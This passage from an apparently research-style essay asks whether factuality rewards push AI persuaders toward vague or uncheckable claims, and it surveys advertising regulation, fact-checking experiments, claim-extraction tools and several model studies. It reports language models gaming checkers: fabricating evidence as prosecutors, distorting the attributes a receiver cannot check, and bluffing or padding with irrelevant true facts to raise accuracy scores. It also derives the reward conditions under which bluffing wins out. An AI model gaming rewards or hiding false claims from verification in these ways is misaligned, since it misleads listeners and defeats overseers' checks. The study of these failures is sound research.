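*The Way People Lie in Markets* (2022) describes an experiment closer to training against a checker. People played a game several times with a partner who knew less than they did. The partner could discover some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. Players who had a reputation to protect replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. The experimenters concluded that reputation has limited power to root out fraud when people can tell deniable lies.

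A deniable lie can be as precise as any other lie, as long as the listener has no way to establish the truth. In a persuader's message, the nearest equivalent is a made-up statistic without a source, or a confident account of a private conversation. A fact-checker will still reach an inconclusive verdict on such a claim, however detailed it is, so anyone who looks only for vaguer wording will miss this form of drift toward uncheckable claims.

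### Advertising after the proof requirement

The longest record of people writing persuasive messages under supervision comes from American advertising. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, began demanding evidence from major advertisers in the summer of 1971. In a case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC warned that a claim made without a "reasonable basis" would break the law whether or not it was true. The advertiser has to have the evidence, so the regulator does not have to prove the claim false. This is like a factuality reward that counts inconclusive claims as unsupported.

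*Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising* (Preston, 1987) sorts the FTC's orders about misleading references to tests and surveys by how openly the advertisement referred to them. The most open advertisements showed the test itself. In a television commercial from around 1960, a razor appeared to shave sandpaper covered in Rapid Shave cream. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on a sheet of plexiglas, and the FTC held that the demonstration was deceptive even if the cream worked as well as the commercial showed.

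After the FTC banned such demonstrations, advertisers shifted to mentioning tests without showing them, either as proof or merely as support. From the early 1970s, the FTC also acted against unsupported mentions, and the typical case became an advertisement that mentioned no test but implied that scientific evidence existed. Preston calls this "the ultimate fallback position", because it leaves no explicit reference for anyone to challenge. The FTC responded by treating the implication as a claim that needed support.

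The Northgate persuader could drop even its vague mention of studies and write only "free buses get children to school", which still suggests that there is evidence. An automated checker could follow the FTC and extract the implied claim, but it would then have to decide what a reader would take a sentence to imply.

Preston studied legal orders rather than a sample of advertisements, so the trend he describes from explicit to implied claims could reflect what the FTC chose to prosecute as well as what advertisers wrote. He says only that advertisers "apparently" fall back. *The impact of regulation on advertising* (Kassarjian and Kassarjian, 1988) analysed the claims in advertisements for antiperspirants, skin lotions, prepared foods and pet foods in 16 consumer magazines from 1970, 1976 and 1984, before, during and after the burst of regulation. The 1976 advertisements gave consumers less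 information than the 1970 ones, but the information was of better quality. By 1984 advertisers seemed to be returning to their old ways.

The advertisements gave less information of better quality, much as the Italian MPs made fewer checkable statements but a higher share of true ones. The advertising study has no comparison group, and the Kassarjians themselves hedge the claim that regulation caused the change. Still, advertisers had partly returned to their earlier practices by 1984, which suggests that whatever they had learned depended on pressure from the regulator.

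Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, reached a more favourable view. They examined how heavily firms advertised, which media they used and how new competitors fared, and concluded that the proof requirement had made advertising more credible. This is compatible with the other studies, because they measured the effect on markets rather than the wording of advertisements, and a rule can make the remaining claims more believable while firms make fewer of them. But it is evidence against the idea that a proof requirement only teaches people to evade it.

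### How a politician's incentives differ from a training reward

An Italian MP in the experiment received one verdict in 16 weeks and had little reason to expect another soon, whereas an AI persuader in training gets a score on every reply. If a single public verdict can roughly halve an MP's incorrect statements, constant scoring should change a persuader's behaviour much more. It will also reinforce any way around the checker much more consistently. The persuader doesn't have to think of an evasion, as an MP would, because training can teach it one that first appears by chance if that evasion is rewarded often enough.

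Politicians also face restraints other than fact-checking. An interviewer can ask for the figure behind a vague claim, and an opponent can mock the claim. The leaders in the laboratory game seem to have been somewhat reluctant to lie even without outside pressure. An AI persuader's reward includes none of these restraints unless the developer adds them.

Politicians can also stay silent more easily than an AI persuader can. The fact-checked MPs made about an eighth fewer statements, and an MP loses little by not mentioning unemployment for a week. An AI persuader has to reply on every turn. It can write a shorter message, but it has more reason than an MP to replace a doubtful claim instead of just dropping it. The small shift toward uncheckable statements in Italy may therefore understate the shift that training would cause.

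Other differences between MPs and models favour true claims. In the experiment, Pagella Politica published verdicts only on incorrect statements, so an MP gained nothing from the fact-checker by making a correct one. This works like a flat penalty for false claims, and the number of correct statements did not change. Training on claim-level accuracy usually rewards true claims as well. Finding the right figure is also easier for a model with web search than for a busy MP, at least on subjects where such a figure exists.

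## What language models do when errors are penalised

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a persuader with a factuality reward and reported what share of its statements a checker could not score, so there is no direct evidence on drift towards uncheckable claims. The nearest experiments each lack part of this set-up. Liu and colleagues, for example, base their rewards on a simulated listener's beliefs, so the rewards measure persuasion but not truth. Another team penalised persuaders for misconduct but did not report how many vague statements they made. Several teams have trained models against fact-checkers, but only to answer questions, not to persuade.

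### Persuaders penalised for misconduct

The closest experiment is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, in which Boyi Wei and three colleagues trained language models to argue as prosecutors. They used 1,221 criminal cases that London's Old Bailey court heard between 1674 and 1913, each with a numbered list of evidence. The prosecutor, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, presented its case in three rounds. After each round, a second language model acting as judge estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small term for using the right format.

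This reward made the prosecutors much more persuasive and much less honest. Against a "stubborn" judge who started at a 10% probability of guilt, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 training steps. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, tried no later than 1913, it invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house, decades before such video existed.

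The simulated judge favoured specific claims more than a human listener would. The researchers told the judge that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which makes precise fabrications unusually effective. They also told the stubborn judge to heavily discount weak, vague or purely rhetorical arguments. People are probably harder to fool with an invented document and easier to persuade with a confident generality, so this environment is likely to understate any drift toward vague claims.

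Wei and colleagues then had a language model audit each game for 11 forbidden strategies and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. Since the stubborn judge's belief could rise by 0.9 at most, a single violation cancelled a third of the most the prosecutor could gain. After 200 steps, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer forbidden strategies per game, but their effect on the judge grew by only 27% and 26%. Fine-tuning the models on clean transcripts by GPT-5.4-mini before applying the penalty gave the best results, cutting forbidden strategies by 72% and 60.5% and increasing the effect on the judge by 31% and 48.5%.

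Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as dictating what the judge should believe or misstating the burden of proof. Distortion, which includes fabricating evidence and misrepresenting real evidence, fell less. One reason may be that the penalty depends on whether a strategy appears in a game, not how often, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without increasing the penalty. Training the prosecutors to recognise fabrication made them almost perfectly accurate at it, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

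The most important detail for vagueness is the auditor's narrow definition of fabrication. Wei and colleagues adopted it because a language model could not reliably identify fabricated evidence when simply asked to. A false claim counted as fabrication only if it invented a specific, checkable fact, such as a named person, a document, a date or a number, that appeared nowhere in the evidence. The auditor put everything else that went beyond the evidence on a separate list that did not count as fabrication, including descriptions such as "suspicious", statements that something was missing and conclusions of any kind, "however unjustified". Doubtful cases also had to go on this list. The separate test for misrepresentation also exempted general declarations that the evidence was overwhelming.

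The prosecutors therefore had a reason to replace invented facts with unsupported descriptions, and the auditor recorded both. But the researchers do not report whether the auditor's list of other unsupported statements grew during training, or which of the 31 permitted strategies became more common. Counting the statements on that list before and after training would come closer to measuring drift than anything they published, and would not require a new experiment if they kept the auditor's output.

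One published transcript gives some idea of what the penalised models did. After training with the penalty and the clean examples, the smaller model argued the same theft case without the confession or the video. It planned in its reasoning to use logical appeal and framing. In the second round it presented no new evidence but restated the same facts in darker terms, ending with "evidence of deliberate away-from-the-light conduct". The simulated judge had instructions to discount rhetoric, but its belief in the defendants' guilt rose from 35% to 82%. The facts behind the description were real, and the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it cannot show that such language became more common.

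The fixed list of evidence makes an auditor's work easier than a fact-checker's. If a prosecutor mentions a witness who is not on the list, the auditor can be sure that the witness is invented. A fact-checker would have to rule out every study on the web to be as sure that the Northgate persuader's claim that "studies show large gains" is invented. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on forbidden strategies in 30 transcripts. A factuality reward that relies on web search probably could not match this reliability, and it would leave more room for vague claims than the Old Bailey penalty did.

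### Models that know what the other side can check

Some models exploit the limits of a checker without being trained to. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had pairs of language models play a game called MixTalk. One model, the sender, knows the true attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and describes them to a receiver that tries to estimate them. The receiver has tools that can check half of the attributes, but it can use them only a few times. The sender gains points when the receiver overestimates certain attributes, is penalised slightly for each attribute it mentions, and loses points if a reliable check contradicts it. Both models know the rules and which attributes can be checked.

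The table shows how much five models distorted the attributes in the smaller, 12-attribute version of the game. The scores weight each attribute by how much it matters to the sender.

| Sender | Distortion of checkable attributes | Distortion of uncheckable attributes | Attributes omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
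| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Three of the five models distorted the uncheckable attributes more. GPT-5 mini had the largest relative gap, since it almost never misstated attributes the receiver could check. Gemini 3 Flash distorted the checkable attributes more in this version, but in the larger one, with 24 attributes, it distorted the uncheckable ones more (0.21 against 0.07). GPT-4.1 mini left out about half of the attributes and reported the rest truthfully. The gaps may partly reflect the weights, because the uncheckable attributes may matter less to the sender than the checkable ones.

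Mahmud and colleagues also changed how much the receiver could check, using Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. With no checking and no cost for making claims, both kinds of distortion rose sharply. When the receiver could see the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped lying but left out whatever was unfavourable.

The sender's claims in this game were precise even when nobody could check them, so the results concern deniable lies more than vague language. They do suggest that a persuader needs no training to treat checkable and uncheckable statements differently, as long as it knows which is which. Nobody would normally tell a persuader in training what its fact-checker misses, but it would learn this gradually from the rewards for its replies. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

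### Factuality training and true but general statements

Experiments that train models for factuality without rewarding persuasion show how models raise an accuracy score. The most detailed are by Chen and colleagues at Meta, who built the S/(1 + T) reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to write long answers to factual questions, and tested the reward with and without its other terms. One of these terms rewards detail, measured by the number of claims that the evidence supports. Another rewards relevance by giving a bonus when a language model rates the new answer above one that the original model wrote.

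The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Accuracy | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
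| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the most accurate answers and the largest number of supported claims, yet GPT-4o preferred those answers least. The model had raised both scores by adding general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term solved most of the problem but left accuracy about six points below the highest score.

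Chen and colleagues measured a shift toward general and irrelevant statements, not toward uncheckable ones. The fact-checker had extracted the general statements and found evidence for them, so they were checkable and might even have raised the checkable share of claims. The study did not count the sentences that the extraction step skipped, and all its judges were language models rather than people.

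A persuader could use the same trick to protect its false claims. The Northgate message has six true claims and four false ones, so adding four safe facts about the benefits of education would raise its accuracy from 60% to 71% without removing any false claims. A reward for belief change would work partly like the relevance term, because facts about immigration law don't persuade people to support free bus passes. But it would do little to discourage on-topic padding. "Children who attend school regularly tend to read better" is easy to confirm and loosely supports the persuader's case, but it gives no evidence that free passes improve attendance.

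Amatya and colleagues found other ways to gain without becoming more truthful when they retrained the five published methods on the same Llama model. None of the methods fully reproduced its published results, and apart from two cases with long answers, none improved significantly on the original model. Where scores did rise, the cause was often something that the metric ignored:

- **Refusals.** The released version of KnowRL, the method that gives +1 for declining to answer, declined most questions in a test of short facts. Because that test's metric left out refusals, the model's score rose from 2.0 to 5.7.
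- **Brevity.** FAITH, which trains on short questions with known answers, reduced the model's answers to one word even when the prompt asked for a biography.
- **Irrelevant facts.** With the reward by Chen and colleagues, 36% of biographies contained true claims that had nothing to do with the prompt. Removing irrelevant claims lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

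The retraining of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it is a weak test of the published gains. The evidence on what the metrics ignore is stronger, since the same problem appeared across several methods. Amatya and colleagues did not measure vagueness. Of the three shortcuts, a reward for belief change would discourage refusals and one-word answers, which change few minds, but a vague statement still makes an argument.

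### Evidence that models simply make fewer claims

Other experiments suggest that a model under this pressure mostly drops its false claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a language model found nothing anywhere in it that contradicted web pages on the subject, and 0 otherwise. After training, the number of claims in a long answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones stayed at about 8.7, so unsupported claims fell from about 21 to about five. The Italian MPs showed the same pattern.

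This training also did little harm to the model's general helpfulness. Its score on a standard test of instruction-following fell by 1.4%, against 22.8% for a model trained with VeriScore accuracy as the reward. The researchers penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and stopped training if its score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Rewarding belief change as well would push the model away from its original behaviour, so these safeguards might work less well.

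It is unclear from the claim counts whether vague sentences replaced the missing claims. The reward would not have discouraged vague sentences, because it penalises a statement only if a web page contradicts it, and statements that no page addresses go unpenalised. It can even encourage vagueness more than a reward for average accuracy does. Suppose a persuader makes ten specific claims, each with a 95% chance of passing. The chance that all ten pass is 60%. If the persuader makes five of them too vague to contradict, the chance rises to 77%, and it loses no credit for accuracy because the reward gives nothing extra for true claims.

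*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closest to directly observing vagueness after factuality training. It fine-tuned models on their own texts about people, books, films and medical terms, after removing the claims that seemed false. Human annotators found the resulting texts "more vague overall". The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and Gemma, which are now several generations old. After training, Mistral's accuracy on biographies rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 63.1 to 10.5 and refusals rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. Multiplying accuracy by the number of claims gives about 19 correct claims per biography before training and 8 after.

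Some of this loss comes from the study's design. The researchers limited the number of claims in each training text so that they could compare their methods at equal length, and a model trained on short texts writes short ones. A comparison version that kept claims at random reached an accuracy of 53.4% with 12.5 claims per answer, so about half of the gain in accuracy came without any selection for truth. The annotators' verdict shows that more accurate text can also be vaguer, but not that a reward taught the models to avoid a checker, because the models were fine-tuned on edited text and had no score to maximise.

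A better fact-checker might reduce these problems but would probably not remove them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer, while a second model judged whether each answer met them. During training, rubric scores rose while the overall quality of the answers fell. A stronger judge roughly halved this decline (from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions), but quality still fell even when the judge applied the criteria correctly, because the rubrics rewarded complete coverage more directly than they penalised wordy, irrelevant or inaccurate answers. A factuality reward that does not cover vague statements has a similar problem, which checking specific claims more accurately would not fix.

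### When training favours a claim that nobody can check

These experiments show several shortcuts but do not predict when a model will take one. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives such a prediction for a simpler choice and tests it on small models. In one task, the model reads a short computer program and decides whether it has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running the program. If it answers "correct", the answer cannot be confirmed, but the model gets a fixed reward anyway. Answering "correct" on a program that has a bug is therefore a bluff that is always rewarded.

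Let *b* be the payment for the bluff, *r* the payment for a confirmed bug, and *p* the chance that the model's evidence of a bug passes the check. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples *n* answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If *k* of the answers are bluffs, the average reward is expected to be

(*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*,

and a bluff beats this average by

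((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (*b* − *pr*).

Bluffing therefore becomes more common whenever *b* is greater than *pr*, however many of the sampled answers are bluffs, as long as the group contains both bluffs and honest answers. Honest answers should survive when *pr* is greater than *b*. For example, if the model's evidence passes 70% of the time and a confirmed bug earns a reward of 1, a bluff that earns 0.8 will take over and a bluff that earns 0.6 will not.

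The researchers tested this in seven conditions, including logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics, on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, but most runs well below 1 did. These collapses looked permanent, with at most 3% honest answers left. Once a model almost never tries to give evidence, the groups contain only bluffs and training has nothing better to reinforce.

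Runs just below the threshold could either stay honest or collapse. Training against a real checker also makes the model better at producing evidence that passes, which raises *p*. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the spread of bluffing and the improvement of honest attempts. In one set of logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first became much less honest, then recovered as the pass rate rose from 77% to about 86%. As a control, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no reward for improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine random-reward runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a real checker, five stayed honest, two collapsed and two had no clear outcome.

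A persuader faces a similar choice when it decides between a specific claim and a vague one. Suppose the specific version adds *g* more points of belief change than the vague version, and the developer subtracts a penalty *λ* for every claim that the checker rejects. The listener doesn't know about the rejection, so the claim persuades either way, and being specific pays only if

*g* > (1 − *p*)*λ*.

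If 80% of the persuader's specific claims pass the fact-check and each adds *g* points of persuasion, training favours them over vague claims that persuade nobody only when the penalty per false claim is less than five times *g*. Hackenburg and colleagues associated each claim with 0.30 points in 2025. At that value, a penalty above 1.5 points would favour even a vague version that persuaded nobody, and a penalty above 0.75 points would favour one that kept half of the effect. A developer who wants to eliminate false claims might well choose a heavier penalty than that.

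The persuader's access to facts may matter as much as the size of the penalty. A persuader that can search the web may learn to find specific claims that pass fact-checking, which would make such claims worthwhile again. Where little evidence exists, the share of its claims that pass cannot rise much. A persuader that becomes vague early in training also stops making the specific claims that training would have to reinforce.

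Bottman and Oblomkov also found a complication that probably applies to persuaders. "Correct" is the right answer for a program without a bug, so training on those programs strengthens the same answer that serves as a bluff on buggy ones. Runs just above the threshold therefore became less honest at first, and on programs their honesty fell almost to zero before rising again. The early fall disappeared when the researchers trained one model only on buggy programs, at the same reward ratio. Persuaders also have legitimate uses for uncheckable statements. "Every child deserves that chance" is reasonable in an argument about bus passes, but rewarding it there may also encourage such statements where they hide a lack of evidence.

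Increasing the reward for honest answers helps only up to a point. At a reward ratio of 3, both models that reviewed programs found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. A model trained to persuade might similarly fill its message with precise figures that the argument does not need. Starting with a large reward and reducing it after the model had improved worked better. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward ratio where models without this preparation fell to between 4% and 15%.

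These tasks differ from persuasion. Each item had a single correct answer, and a bluff was a definite wrong answer rather than a vague one. The experiments were short, used small models and did not include open-ended writing. The condition for bluffing follows from how the algorithm compares answers, so it should broadly apply to persuaders, but the exact thresholds may not.

The collapsed models still had the information they needed to answer honestly. Before training one model on the logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. They then applied the classifier unchanged to ten copies of the model that had learned to bluff. It still ranked the puzzles almost correctly, even though the copies gave the same answer to nearly all of them. If the same is true of persuaders, a model that has learned to write "large gains"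 may still be able to give the 3% figure when asked.

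## Sorting statements into checkable and uncheckable

Most of the experiments above report how many claims a model made and how many were true, but not what else it wrote. To measure drift, an auditor has to sort every statement in a message, including those a fact-checker would skip.

### The procedure

The auditor first splits the message into statements, a process with no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim for each state, and further splitting eventually produces "California exists". They also ran four extraction tools over the same 396 chatbot answers. In sentences where a tool found any claims, it found an average of 2.9 to 4.6, depending on the tool. An auditor therefore has to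 decide how finely to split statements and do so consistently.

A workable unit is the smallest assertion a reader could accept or reject by itself. Splitting further can lose the point of a sentence. For example, "The council ended the trial to pay for a car park" could be split into one claim about the trial and another about the car park, and both may be true even if the council ended the trial for a different reason.

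The auditor then restores missing context, because "attendance rose by 3%" means little without the place and the year. Missing context can also change the verdict. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a man defends government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, and a tool extracts only that he "supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find him opposing regulation of something else and wrongly call the claim false. To test for this, the researchers wrote the most explicit version of each extracted claim, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. For all four tools, the verdicts differed for about one claim in eight.

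Next, the auditor asks whether the statement makes clear who did what, when, and how much. A missing detail doesn't matter if only one reading is plausible. In a sentence about halting the Florida recount, for example, "the court" can only be the US Supreme Court.

The last question is whether evidence that could settle the statement exists today. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators to ignore this question and ask only whether a sentence could be verified in principle. That instruction suits an extraction tool, which works before any search, but in an audit it would count a detailed lie about a private conversation as checkable. The auditor should also note whether a statement lacks detail or lacks evidence, because the two kinds are usually left out of the score at different steps.

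### The main types of uncheckable statement

"Experts agree that free buses keep children in school" is an unattributed generality. It names no expert, and it is unclear how many would have to disagree to make it false. Claimify, the tool that Metropolitansky and Larson built, skipped a sentence about "many archaeological discoveries" because the sentence did not name any. But Claimify's instructions tell it to keep a sentence saying that some economists expect a new regulation to double production costs at once, while others expect a gradual rise. A checker can confirm that sentence by finding one economist on each side, just as one expert is enough to confirm "some experts say".

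**Predictions.** "Attendance will climb once every child has a pass" describes something that has not happened. Claimify skips speculation such as "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare". If only part of a sentence is speculative, Claimify keeps the rest. From a sentence about organisms threatened by human activity, it kept the threats but removed the warning that the organisms might not survive much longer. A persuader can therefore attach a frightening forecast to a true fact and still get full credit for the fact.

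**Counterfactuals.** Nobody has a record of what would have happened if Northgate had introduced free passes in 2020, and the best available evidence would be an estimate based on similar towns. VeriScore's instructions exclude hypotheticals, including anything phrased with "would be". Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence that quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back" and adds that the sport's history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. Only the quotation counts as a claim, so the checker confirms that Garnett said it but does not evaluate the argument it supports.

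**Statistics without a source.** "One in five Northgate parents has kept a child at home because of the fare" is specific enough to check. A tool like VeriScore will extract it, because its instructions focus the model on names and numbers. But if nobody has surveyed the parents, a search for evidence will find nothing.

The effect on training depends on how the developer treats inconclusive verdicts. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and trained a reward model only on the supported and refuted ones. That model scores every claim in a new answer without searching. Because its training data included no labelled examples of claims that nobody can settle, its score for an invented survey result depends on how plausible the result looks.

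Causal claims that don't state the size of the effect can be hard to check, though a tool may well extract them as checkable. "Free bus travel improves attendance" doesn't specify a place or an amount, so a trial that raised attendance by 1% would support it, and a trial elsewhere that found no effect would not clearly refute it. The verdict may depend on which study the search returns. A search can also confirm that two events happened without showing that one caused the other. Song and colleagues' three annotators could not agree on whether a 1968 karate victory had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists.

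**Value judgements that imply facts.** "It is shameful that the council scrapped the trial to pay for a car park" is an opinion, but it assumes that the council had that motive. A tool that labels the whole sentence an opinion will miss the factual claim. Claimify tries to separate fact from opinion. Given a sentence saying that a partnership between two companies illustrates the power of innovation, it keeps only the fact that the partnership exists. This works less well when the fact is only implied. "Northgate's children deserve better than empty classrooms" suggests that absence is high, but contains no phrase that a tool could extract and check.

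### Hard cases

Some predictions become checkable later. "Attendance will rise by at least 2% by next July, with a probability of 70%" has a date, a threshold and a probability, so the auditor can label it "checkable later" and score it in July. "Attendance could rise" can never be scored this way because it has none of the three. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The first forecast would score 0.09 if attendance rose by at least 2% and 0.49 if it didn't. One result can't show that 70% was the wrong probability, so the auditor needs many forecasts from the same persuader.

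A statistic can be checkable even if it has no source. "Bus fares in Northgate rose by 10% last year" cites nothing, but anyone can look up the fares. A citation also doesn't show that a claim is true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined a web-searching chatbot and found that 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones had citations.

The auditor therefore has to decide how hard to look for evidence. Song and colleagues rechecked by hand 15 claims that their annotators had found inconclusive. Two were too vague to check, and they confirmed one by reading the full web page instead of the search extract. Further searches on the other 12 found only a weak contradiction of one claim. This suggests that a longer search won't settle most claims that a reasonable search leaves inconclusive, though 15 is a small sample.

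Hedges are harder to sort because they can be honest. *Honest hedging* reports real uncertainty, while *evasive hedging* suggests a strong claim without committing the persuader to it. "The council's trial suggests a gain of about 3%, though it lasted only one term" gives a reason for doubt that the auditor can check. "Some experts say gains could reach 30%" gives no reason for doubt, and the reader may still remember the 30%.

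An auditor can ask whether the strength of the wording matches the evidence, whether the message gives a reason for the doubt, and whether the conclusion is as cautious as the claim. If a message says that passes "may" help and then concludes that the council is depriving children of an education, it has dropped the uncertainty from its conclusion. A hedge can be honest without giving a checkable reason, as with a plain "I don't know."

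Sorting statements only by whether they are hedged is easier but less useful. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a contest for systems that detect false output, two annotators labelled answers from 17 models. They labelled an unsupported claim as a hallucination if it was presented as fact, but a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty only as an error. Their agreement was almost perfect. If a reward used the same rule, however, a persuader could avoid the more serious label by adding "perhaps" to its false claims.

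### Where existing tools draw the line

FActScore, from 2023, was the earliest of these tools and did not separate checkable from uncheckable statements. It splits an answer into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues assume that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate. They tested the tool on biographies partly because these contain specific information rather than vague statements. On other text, it may count an opinion as an error. Of 30 unsupported facts they examined from the chatbot that searched the web, five were subjective remarks. They warn that the score may not suit writing that includes "intentional or implicit deception", which is what an auditor of a persuader looks for.

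SAFE, from 2024, extended this approach to open-ended questions by checking each fact against web search results. Song and colleagues criticised it for reusing FActScore's extraction instructions, which led it to extract statements such as "I am 1000% better" and "All My Sons has key themes". SAFE also discards facts that it judges irrelevant to the question. On five texts, this step removed 11% of 211 claims, more than half of which were relevant.

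VeriScore was a response to these problems, and human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. Its instructions exclude advice, fiction, opinion, personal experiences and hypotheticals. They do not mention forecasts phrased with "will" or quantities such as "many", so the language model that follows them has to classify these without guidance.

VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an answer, which is slow for training. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained a small model on VeriScore's output to extract and check all the claims at once, 6.6 times faster. One of the model's four recurring faults is extracting statements with vague phrases or pronouns that make no sense out of context. The first author reviewed 401 claims the model extracted from 21 answers and judged about 10% of them unverifiable, because the answers left out details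 such as names or dates.

The same review found that VeriFastScore missed claims in 29% of the answers, and did worse when an answer mixed factual and non-factual content. In half of these cases it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. It gave a wrong verdict on 8.5% of claims, and in three quarters of those errors it accepted a claim that it should have rejected. The review was small and done by one of the tool's developers, but persuasion normally mixes facts with appeals, so the omissions could matter a great deal if an AI developer used the tool as a reward.

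Claimify selects sentences with verifiable content, resolves ambiguous wording and then breaks the sentences into claims. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It dropped a sentence that said solar power emits no greenhouse gas and could dominate the US electricity grid "as early as 10 years from now", partly because nothing showed what year "now" was. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a claim-extraction contest, uses the same rule. The rule keeps a tool from attributing claims to writers that they didn't make. In training with a factuality reward, though, an unclear "they" could keep a false figure in the same sentence from being checked.

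Metropolitansky and Larson compared the tools with human labels of whether each sentence contained a factual claim. The labelers found a claim in 63% of the sentences.

| Tool | Sentences in which it found a claim | Share of claim-bearing sentences it caught | Share of claim-free sentences it skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.7% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| VeriScore | 40.4% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 58.3% | 93.9% | 88.3% |

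The share of sentences with something to check would be 40%, 58% or 99% for the same texts, depending on the tool. Comparing a persuader before and after training only makes sense if the auditor uses the same tool both times. VeriScore also missed about a third of the sentences with factual claims, so a persuader could learn to avoid checks by putting its doubtful claims in sentences like those, without making the claims vaguer.

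The comparison probably favours Claimify, because the researchers left out the sentences that it had dropped as ambiguous. The researchers also developed Claimify, and one of them was an annotator whose labels settled many disagreements. The texts were answers that Microsoft's Copilot wrote after searching the web. A persuader's messages would probably contain more appeals and implied claims, which are harder to sort.

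### How well people and models agree on the labels

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, which are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators reached an alpha of 0.44 in their first practice round. They reached 0.54 after discussing their disagreements and 0.72 on the main set of sentences. Alpha was 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both annotators were confident. People can therefore learn to sort sentences fairly consistently, but many of the remaining disagreements involve sentences they are unsure about.

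A newer study of scientific papers, *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), reports an alpha of 0.80 for finding sentences that make claims. That estimate is based on 60 sentences, and its 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.92. Scientific writing is also more explicit than most political argument.

Benchmarks can also look more reliable because their designers remove the hard cases. In *MUCH* (2025), a test of systems that detect false claims, agreement between two people rose from 0.80 to 0.92 after the researchers filtered out samples with ambiguous claims. Filtering makes sense for testing a detector, but ambiguous claims are the ones that matter for studying drift. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) puts opinions, satire and unverifiable claims under one label, "Other",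 so its dataset could not be used to train a tool to tell them apart.

Agreement between people and machines can be much lower. When Amatya and colleagues compared their two annotators' labels with automatic ones, kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.62, depending on the annotator and the type of label. Causal language seems to be difficult for models too. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven language models classified 186 statements by the strength of their causal claims. Agreement among the models, measured by alpha, was 0.56, below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. All seven had the same written rules and worked examples, so better instructions might not be enough to make such labels reliable.

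### One message sorted twice

The following invented message from the Northgate persuader contains ten statements:

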